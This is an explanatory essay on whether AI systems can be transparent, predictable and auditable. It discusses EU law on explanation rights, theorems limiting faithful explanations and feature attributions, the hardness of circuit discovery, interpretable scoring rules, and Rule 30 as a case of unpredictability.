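# Can AI systems be fully transparent, predictable and auditable?

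## The three demands and what each one means

Legislators, ethicists and engineers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent, predictable and auditable. Transparency is the degree to which people can see and understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. Predictability is the degree to which someone can correctly say what a system will do. Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can establish whether a system meets a stated standard. Proposals for governing AI often include all three demands.

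Evidence about a system comes from inspection and outcome monitoring. Inspection examines the system's code, its internal activity while it runs, and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a neural network computes. Outcome monitoring tracks what the system does in use and what follows from that, as regulators do when they watch approved medicines for side effects. Much depends on how far one kind of evidence can substitute for the other.

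### Early statements of the demands

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the early 2010s by the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, lists all three properties together. They imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never receives applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping, and in a test of ten applications that human judges rate as equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

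According to the paper, finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of explicit questions), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The paper concludes that algorithms with social roles should be "transparent to inspection". But in the story, evidence about outcomes (approval statistics and a ten-person test) exposes the fault, while the bank's one fact about the algorithm's inputs is falsely reassuring. Inspecting the algorithm afterwards helps to find the cause.

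Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this to courts, where judges follow precedent even when a fresh decision might be better, because people need to know how a court will read a contract before they sign it. They only list auditability, without a similar explanation, alongside responsibility and incorruptibility. These criteria already apply to humans who perform social functions, and also apply to an algorithm that takes over their work.

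The next part of the chapter is hard to reconcile with the demand for predictability. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. If they had typed in a good move for each position, the program would have played no better than they did. They did have justified confidence that its moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that the particular actions of any AI that works across many fields may also be unpredictable, "even if the programmers do everything right". They admit that this sounds bad, like an engineer who has no idea how an airplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. Their solution is to verify what the system is trying to do. This relies on inspection rather than prediction, and the inspection would be demanding because somebody would have to work out a system's aims by examining its workings.

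Luke Muehlhauser drew on safety engineering in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He described what he took to be a common view, that testing a system as a black box, by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but that a system people can inspect allows further checks. Engineers can look for contradictions in a logic-based program, whose knowledge consists of statements with exact meanings, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. They have done this for parts of pacemakers, flight controls and rail controls.

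The methods that predict best, including neural networks, are usually the hardest to interpret, while more readable methods, such as rule systems, decision trees and linear models, usually predict less well. Muehlhauser saw an opportunity to invest deliberately in both transparent methods and techniques for making opaque methods clearer. Developers have since favored opaque methods. The leading AI systems are neural networks, so only the second kind of investment can make them more transparent.

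Muehlhauser was cautious about the common view, and the questions he left open are still relevant. A logic-based system of 200 rules may be easy to follow, but he asked whether one with 100,000 would be. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface through which people view it. The safety researcher John Fox had pointed out in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

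### How a neural network produces an output

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Suppose a bank's network receives an applicant's income, $x_1$, in tens of thousands of euros, and number of missed payments, $x_2$. One unit of the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

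With weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum for an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed one payment is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. A second missed payment brings the sum to −0.5, so the unit outputs zero. Other units do the same calculation with different weights. The next layer takes all these results as its inputs, and this repeats until the last layer outputs a single number, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

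Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. The training program then takes a past customer whose outcome the bank knows, runs the network, and measures the error $L$ between the estimate and what happened. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce that error, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

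$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples until the errors stop shrinking.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are made in the same way. Their inputs are fragments of text turned into numbers, and they are first trained to predict the next fragment of an existing document. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or that solve a problem correctly. In use, the network calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

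Programmers write the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure, and they choose the data, but nobody writes a rule such as "refuse people from this district". If the network follows such a rule, the rule is a by-product of reducing error and is spread over many weights. The program code doesn't reveal it, because the code only describes how to multiply and add, and would be the same if the network didn't discriminate. The weights would differ, but they have no labels. In the two-input unit above, anyone can see that missed payments count against the applicant. Deep inside a network with billions of weights, a unit's inputs are the outputs of thousands of other units, none of which has a name. MIRI quotes an engineer who observed in 1999 that looking at these quantities "yields little explicit information" about why a network produced a certain result.

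### Degrees of transparency, predictability and auditability

A company that publishes a model's weights makes the model transparent in one sense. Outsiders then have white-box access, which lets them examine the weights and internal activity, whereas black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. But they may understand almost none of what they see. An explanation of a single decision goes further, because it tells an applicant or a loan officer why this application failed. The explanation may be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system actually computes, or it may only sound plausible, and the person who receives it usually can't tell which. The most demanding kind of transparency is understanding the whole mechanism well enough to work out how the system would treat kinds of input that nobody has tried. That would make the system much more predictable, but it might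 not make it fully predictable. Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program chose its moves and still had to run it to learn what they were.

Predictability also comes in degrees. Case-level predictability means foreseeing what a system will do on one input. Aggregate predictability means foreseeing how often something will happen over many inputs. An insurer can have the second without the first, knowing roughly how many houses will burn next year but not which ones. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. A bank may know to within a percentage point what share of its borrowers will default, while an applicant cannot guess whether the bank will approve their loan. The bank then has a useful form of predictability, but the people subject to its decisions, whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, do not.

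Effects on society are even harder to predict. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a person whose application seems excellent but is rejected by every bank in the world, for reasons nobody can discover. Whether that happens depends on how many banks use similar systems and how they use the results, so testing one system in isolation would not reveal it.

Auditability depends on institutions more than the other two demands do. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with standards fixed beforehand. An auditor therefore needs a standard specific enough to check. "Approval rates for equally qualified groups must not differ by more than two percentage points" is specific enough, for example, while "the system must be fair" is too vague. The auditor also needs access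 to the system, which may be black-box or white-box and may extend to training data and staff. Finally, the auditor needs records, such as logs of past decisions and documents on how the developer built and tested the system. The paper reports that these are often poor because developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional in a fast-moving industry.

The remaining condition is independence. A company's internal auditors can correct a product before release, but according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not find them credible, partly because companies rarely publish the auditors' findings. External auditors are more credible, but if they come in only after release, harm may spread before anyone acts on what they find.

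The same authors hold that an auditor can evaluate a system even if it is not transparent or explainable, although both qualities help. This is plainly right for many standards. For example, an auditor can check the two-point limit on approval rates from decision records alone. A standard that forbids a bank to use address as a stand-in for race is harder to check this way, because it concerns what happens inside the system. How much transparency an audit needs therefore depends on the standard's wording.

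Ordinary software can have some of the three properties without the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new order-routing code on seven of its eight servers in August 2012. The eighth still held a dormant function, which a reused configuration setting switched back on.

In about 45 minutes the system sent millions of orders to the market and the firm lost over 460 million dollars. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that nobody acted on 97 automated alerts sent before trading opened. People had written every line of the code and could have read it, but nobody at the firm foresaw what it would do. The system was easier to audit than to predict. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later established that the firm had broken the SEC's market-access rule and fined it 12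 million dollars.

### How European law words the first demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear what this information had to include. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a split between scholars who find a full right to explanation in the text and those who find only a limited right to be informed.

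The fullest answer so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency disclosed little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. Despite the refusal, the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

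An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the agency should hand over: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also included a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Together, these items combined inspection with outcome evidence.

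The judges in Luxembourg held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The complexity of the process does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

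In effect, the ruling separates understanding from access. CK is owed an explanation she can use, and an authority can obtain the formula behind it. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, and the agency's contradictory score shows why that matters. The court did not have to settle how a company meets this requirement when the scoring system is a large neural network. Anyone with black-box access can change an applicant's income and report what happens to the score. That report accurately describes the outputs and may be enough for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but it reveals little about the procedure.

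The EU's 2024 AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or exam grading, to make them "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for deployers must state the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that may reduce it, foreseeable risks, and how to collect and read the logs. An explanation of the output is required only "where applicable". Although the article's title refers to transparency, much of what it requires concerns predictability and auditability, because accuracy figures are aggregate predictions and logs are records for auditors.

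Under Article 86, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly and adversely affected by a deployer's decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions that a human made based on a system's output, which the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover. The demand is modest in another respect, since a deployer could describe a system's role without knowing how the system works internally. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a stronger reading, in which the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and so must cover the specific data used.

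Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 was not postponed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The Act became generally applicable on the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then. Systems already on the market by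 the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

In Recital 2 of the European Union's amending regulation, the legislators attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to assess conformity. The EU had therefore made transparency a legal duty before it had the means to audit compliance.

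Shortages of that kind can be fixed with more time and effort. Deep Blue's moves would remain unpredictable even then, if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that its programmers had to give up foreseeing them to build a player better than themselves. A neural network's unreadable weights might also be unavoidable in a capable system, or better instruments might make them readable. The empirical question is therefore which gaps between transparency, predictability and auditability are unavoidable, and which result from present methods.

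## Mathematical limits on explaining a capable system

Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has complete access to it, because the weights and the program that runs them fully specify how the model turns inputs into outputs. But if the model has 70 billion weights, a person reading one per second without a break would need about 2,200 years to finish, and would still understand hardly anything about how the model works.

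A completely faithful explanation of a neural network always exists, but people also want one they can understand. Several researchers have tried to prove that no explanation of a capable system can be both completely faithful and understandable. Their theorems are guaranteed to hold only under the definitions they start from, which sometimes differ from what an applicant, a court or an auditor means by an explanation.

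### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

The broadest result comes from Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. It applies to any form of explanation and to any system that runs on a computer, including chatbots and image generators that use random numbers. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment, where the correct outputs are hard to describe.
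- It performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable to people.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They measure the complexity of the environment using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an output $y$ given an input $x$, written $C(y \mid x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $y$ when it receives $x$. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of these records can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

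Perplexity measures performance. If the system gives the correct output a probability of $Q(y \mid x)$, its perplexity is $1/Q(y \mid x)$, so lower is better. A probability of one in eight means a perplexity of 8 and a base-2 log perplexity of 3 bits. A system that gives the correct output a probability of 1 has a log perplexity of zero.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation $e_x$ completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability that the system produces each possible output for the input $x$. Interpretability is harder to define, so they use shortness in its place. They assume that a very long explanation is always unintelligible, though a short one may be too. Proving that no completely faithful explanation is short therefore also proves that none is interpretable.

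Let $|e_x|$ be the length of the explanation in bits, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over inputs and correct outputs. The theorem is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,|e_X| \;\gtrsim\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[C(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ omits a constant and a term that grows only logarithmically with the explanation's length. Complex outputs make the right side large, and a system that performs well has a small first term, so its explanation has to be long.

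The proof turns a faithful explanation into a way of compressing the correct output. A program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, then assign each output a code word, short for likely outputs and long for unlikely ones. The survey *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* sets out the classical result that an output with probability $p$ needs only about $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits. The explanation followed by the code word for $y$ is a complete description of $y$, because the program can rebuild the code from the explanation and look up the word. By definition, no description of $y$ given $x$ is shorter than $C(y \mid x)$, so the explanation and the code word together must be at least that long.

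### How much the bound requires

The consequences depend on why the correct outputs are complex. Three artificial tasks show the difference, ignoring constants:

| Correct output | Its complexity | Log perplexity of the best possible system | Minimum length of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fresh coin flips | about 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | close to zero |
| One fixed, patternless string of 10,000 digits | about 33,000 bits | zero | about 33,000 bits |
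| The first 10,000 digits of pi | the length of a short program | zero | the length of that program |

Nobody can predict fresh coin flips, so they add equally to the log perplexity and the complexity, and the two contributions cancel. "Every flip is fair" fully explains the best possible system. The patternless string doesn't cancel, because a system that always gets it right must have stored it, and a faithful explanation must contain it too. Suzuki and Wang use an example of this second kind to show that their bound can exceed one based on entropy by any amount. Entropy, $H$, is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the exact probabilities. If they had used entropy to measure complexity, the inequality would imply nothing about explanations, because log perplexity alone is always at least as large as entropy.

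A theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that, in general, average complexity is at most $H + K(P)$, up to a constant, where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that calculates the correct probabilities. Average log perplexity is at least $H$, so the difference is at most $K(P)$, up to the same constant. The explanation therefore never has to be longer than the shortest description of the correct probabilities, apart from that constant. The bound depends on the amount of structure in those probabilities, which here includes stored facts that follow no pattern.

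For a single decision, the bound is very weak. A program can always simply print an output, so the output's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a constant. A bank's decision to approve or refuse takes one bit. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the system refuses this applicant" is a completely faithful explanation because it specifies the output for that applicant, but it is useless to her, as it would have been to the customer in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, who already knew the outcome. Even for a 500-word chatbot answer, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words.

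Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers a network's internal workings if one treats the internal values as part of the output. That makes the output much longer, and the bound can rise accordingly.

It can also rise greatly when one explanation has to cover many inputs. Suppose a system gives the correct phone number for any of a million people, and each number is seven patternless digits. If someone asks for all of them at once, the correct output has a complexity of about 23 million bits, and the same compression argument applies. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang assume, 238 words a minute, a person reading non-stop takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so this explanation would take about 50 hours to read.

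Large language models answer questions about huge numbers of people, places and events, so the bound for a whole model is probably far higher. Nobody knows how high, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang concede that they have little hope of computing their measure in practice. They hypothesize that no short program will match large language models, citing as evidence that computers wrote poor text until such models arrived. The hypothesis is plausible but not part of the proof. The 140-gigabyte file is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest faithful explanation of a 70-billion-weight model.

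### Whether length is the right measure

Suzuki and Wang use figures on human capacity to defend measuring explanations by length. A model with a billion weights is small by current standards, but it holds 16 billion bits, which would take four years of non-stop reading. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, about 233,000 bits. They also answer the objection that a long explanation could be easy to follow if it were regular. A regular explanation has a short equivalent, they argue, so the theorem would rule it out as well.

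That answer does not cover the phone directory, which is long and has no pattern, yet anyone can use it by learning how it is arranged and looking up the rest. An explanation of a network might work the same way, with a short account of its general methods and a long index of what it has stored. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defends this more ambitious hope. It argues that cells, genes and brains also once seemed irreducibly complex, but whole disciplines now understand them well enough to intervene in them, and that a comparable effort should make full interpretation of neural networks possible. No biologist knows all of biology, so the comparison assumes that understanding can be spread over many people and books, whereas Suzuki and Wang's figures concern what one person can read or memorise. A regulator could employ a team to work through such an explanation, but an applicant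 needs one that a single person can follow.

A short explanation can also be unhelpful. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games to a superhuman level, started with only the rules and a learning algorithm. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both are simple to describe, although the resulting network is large. In principle, the rules, the algorithm and the starting point of the random-number generator are enough to rebuild the network exactly, so they are a short and completely faithful explanation in the theorem's sense. But they reveal nothing about why the program prefers one move to another, and a reader would have to repeat the whole training to learn anything from them.

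Kolmogorov complexity has this defect because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their work. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called "epiplexity" that takes computing time into account. It measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separately from what looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random in this sense even though a short program produces it, because nobody without the secret starting number can find a pattern in it in any reasonable time. A theorem about human understanding would need a similar measure, fitted to what people can work out.

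### Scores for individual inputs

A loan officer rarely needs an account of everything a system might do. Feature attribution methods promise something more modest, a score for each input that expresses how much it mattered to one output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people often take as signs of reliability. A method is complete if the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a comparison group, the baseline:

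$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, are complete and linear.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of repayment from income alone. Its estimate is 50 per cent for the baseline applicant, who earns 20,000 euros, and 70 per cent for a woman who earns 40,000. Completeness fixes the score for her income at the difference, 20 points. A model with these values could have an estimate that rises steadily with income, or one that peaks at 35,000 euros and then falls, so that a pay rise would count against her. The score is 20 points in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

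Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. A user who sees only the scores from a complete and linear method cannot count on doing better than random guessing when judging whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to that input. The proof relies on two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, and here the income of 20,000 euros is such a value. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain many functions made of straight-line pieces. This holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, where the scores work.

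The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on a particular network. But the same researchers also found failures on average, both in theory for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. These mistakes could matter in medicine. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit, which does not follow from such scores.

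Users can avoid this problem by changing the input and rerunning the model as many times as necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can outperform elaborate attribution methods once the user has decided exactly what to ask. Their result limits what one set of scores can convey, but the answer may still be easy to get in other ways. Scoring groups of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one by one can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and gives a positive result for group scores.

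### Several correct accounts of one network

Querying a model repeatedly shows what it does but not how it does it. To find out how, researchers look for a mechanism, which is an algorithm and the units that carry it out. Some isolate the units that matter and then interpret them. Others start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for units that match it. Either approach may find more than one mechanism for the same behavior.

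A tiny network shows why. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

One researcher might describe $h_1$ as counting the active inputs and $h_2$ as correcting the output when there are two. Another might describe $h_1$ as detecting "at least one" and $h_2$ as detecting "both", so that the output means "at least one but not both". Both descriptions give the right output for all four inputs.

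An experiment on the internal values can distinguish the two descriptions. When both inputs are 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1. If the experimenter overwrites $h_1$ with 1, the value it has when only one input is active, "at least one" is still true, so the second description predicts no change. The output changes from 0 to −1, as the counting description predicts. This experiment requires white-box access, and no number of ordinary queries could have settled the question.

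Such experiments are less decisive when different parts of a network can produce the same output. For example, a credit model might have two separate groups of units that can each produce a refusal, one from missed payments and the other from the applicant's address. An explanation that mentions only missed payments would pass the test, because the first group can reproduce the refusal by itself, but an auditor who relied on it would miss that the bank uses address as a stand-in for race. Either explanation is enough to predict this refusal, but the auditor needs both to check whether the bank follows a rule about which data it may use.

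### The cost of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much computation such searches require. A circuit is a subset of a network's units. The paper calls a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the network's output by itself, and necessary if it shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. In the credit model above, each of the two groups is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

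A network of only 300 units has $2^{300}$ subsets of units, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. There is probably no fast method that always works, either. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable. Finding necessary circuits is also NP-hard.

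These results hold even for circuits that need to work for only one known input. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers often find circuits that look faithful on a test dataset but fail outside it.

They also studied the problem of finding the smallest set of facts about an applicant that guaranteed a rejection, whatever the rest of the application said. This is close to what a rejected applicant would ask, and it is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

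Like the attribution results, these are worst-case results. They apply to multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form a large part of most language models. Trained networks might have regularities that make the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues judge that the evidence so far is against this. Engineers also solve many NP-hard problems in practice. The search for a small sufficient circuit for one input can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem, a logic problem about true and false statements for which good software exists.

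Some weaker questions are easy to answer. An investigator can switch off units one after another until the output changes. The units that were still on just before the change form a working circuit, and that circuit needs the last unit switched off. It may also contain many units that do nothing useful. A well-known tool for automatic circuit discovery removes components in much the same way. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this explains why the tool finds interesting circuits and why those circuits are often neither minimal nor faithful in general.

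### Models simple enough to read

All this work starts with a network that already exists. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should instead design models to be understandable from the start. On this view, trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could cause great harm in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare.

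For a bank, such a model could be a short scoring rule like this invented one:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 2 |
| Less than two years in current job | 1 |
| Yearly income below 20,000 euros | 1 |

The bank refuses anyone with 4 points or more. An applicant who missed a payment and recently changed jobs gets 3 points and receives the loan. If the applicant also had large debts, the total would be 5 and the bank would refuse, but the applicant could see that paying off enough of the debt would reverse the decision. Only 16 combinations of answers are possible, so an auditor can check every one. The rule itself is a short and completely faithful explanation of each decision. Suzuki and Wang's theorem allows such a model when the task is simple or when the bank accepts worse predictions.

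People in one ethnic group may change jobs more often than people in another, and the points for a new job would then count against that group. This would be visible only in records of applicants and decisions, not in the rule itself. Rudin's proposal makes inspection far easier, but the bank would still need to monitor outcomes.

The proposal also depends on accuracy. Muehlhauser observed in 2013 that readable methods usually predict less well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises Rudin's proposal as requiring deployers to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy before they use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives. The paper predicts that this requirement would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in these decisions.

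Whether two models have "similar" accuracy depends partly on sample size. If a bank tests a model on 1,000 past applicants and it classifies 80 per cent of them correctly, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. A black box that scores one percentage point higher on a separate sample of that size may not be better.

Proving that no good interpretable model exists is feasible only if the law or a regulator first defines "interpretable". Suppose the definition is a rule that uses four of 30 available yes-or-no facts and gives each one, two or three points for or against. There are about 35 million such rules, and a computer can try them all. With ten facts instead of four, there are nearly two quadrillion, and anyone attempting the proof would need a more efficient search or have to accept a weaker guarantee.

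A points table works because each column of data means something, such as income or missed payments. A single pixel in a photograph, or a single fragment of text in a long conversation, means almost nothing by itself. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, so the approach may work beyond tables. But it offers no obvious substitute for a general-purpose chatbot, which has to answer questions that its developers never listed. People who want that capability have to accept a system they can explain only in part.

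### What partial explanations can offer

Suzuki and Wang draw the same conclusion. They recommend that developers explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators assume explanations will never be completely faithful.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model that imitates the original, and proves that one much simpler than the original must differ from it on some input. The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. If the simpler model always matched the original, it would be a program shorter than the shortest one for that function, which is impossible. Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted capability, interpretable explanations and negligible error together. That conclusion is too strong for many practical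 purposes, because the basic result guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that nobody will ever enter.

In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang construct cases in which the correct probabilities are extremely complex, yet a system with a very short explanation performs almost as well as the best possible one. The complexity lies in tiny details that hardly affect performance. These cases show that a complex world does not by itself rule out a simple, nearly optimal system, though nobody knows how common they are among real tasks.

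Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold near one case, rather than for the whole model. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that the system would have approved the loan if they had owed 3,000 euros less, and could confirm this by running the system again. The bank could also explain one property of the system in detail, such as whether changing the address ever changes the decision, and leave the rest unexplained.

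How much error is acceptable depends partly on which cases it affects. Rao distinguishes the average error of an explanation from its worst error. An explanation that matches a credit model for 99 per cent of applicants has a low average error, but it could still be wrong for self-employed applicants if they make up the other 1 per cent. An auditor therefore needs to compare the explanation with the system separately for each group of applicants, which requires only black-box access and enough cases from each group.

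## Theory of prediction and testing

Understanding how a system works sometimes makes it possible to predict what it will do. For example, an applicant who has seen a bank's four-line points table can predict the bank's decision. But nobody knows how to predict the behavior of some very simple systems without running them, even when their rules are fully understood. People also often forecast the results of systems whose workings they cannot see at all.

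### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a procedure that starts with a row of cells, each 1 (black) or 0 (white), and applies a fixed rule to produce one new row after another. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. The complete rule has eight cases:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
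|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary. From a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cells of successive rows form the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on.

Stephen Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) offered 30,000 dollars for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. The first billion cells never settle into a repeating pattern, and 500,025,038 of them are black. This is evidence but not proof, because a sequence can behave one way for a very long time and then change.

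Mathematicians have proved only partial results on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her argument is that the rule also works sideways, so two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left. If both repeated, that whole region would repeat too, and it does not. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever becomes permanently black or white, whatever finite pattern of black cells one starts with. A column might still repeat with a period of two or more. All three prize questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem.

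The third question matters most for prediction. Computing the nth cell by running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ cell updates, or about a trillion for the millionth cell. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any method needing fewer than $n^2$ steps would already be of interest. One kind of shortcut would be a small machine that reads the binary digits of $n$, starting with the last, and outputs the nth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that such a machine would need at least 8,191 internal states, so the result rules out only the simplest machines of this kind.

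### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system "computationally irreducible" if there is no shortcut to computing its future states. In the simplest version, the only way to know step n is to go through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that this is too strict, because someone might reach step n by a slightly different route that is no shorter. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility in a way that allows for such variations, and prove that no method can compute an irreducible system's nth state faster than simulating the system.

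Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules of this type, Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). Rule 30 shows that people can see everything about a system for forty years without learning to predict it, but they may still learn how.

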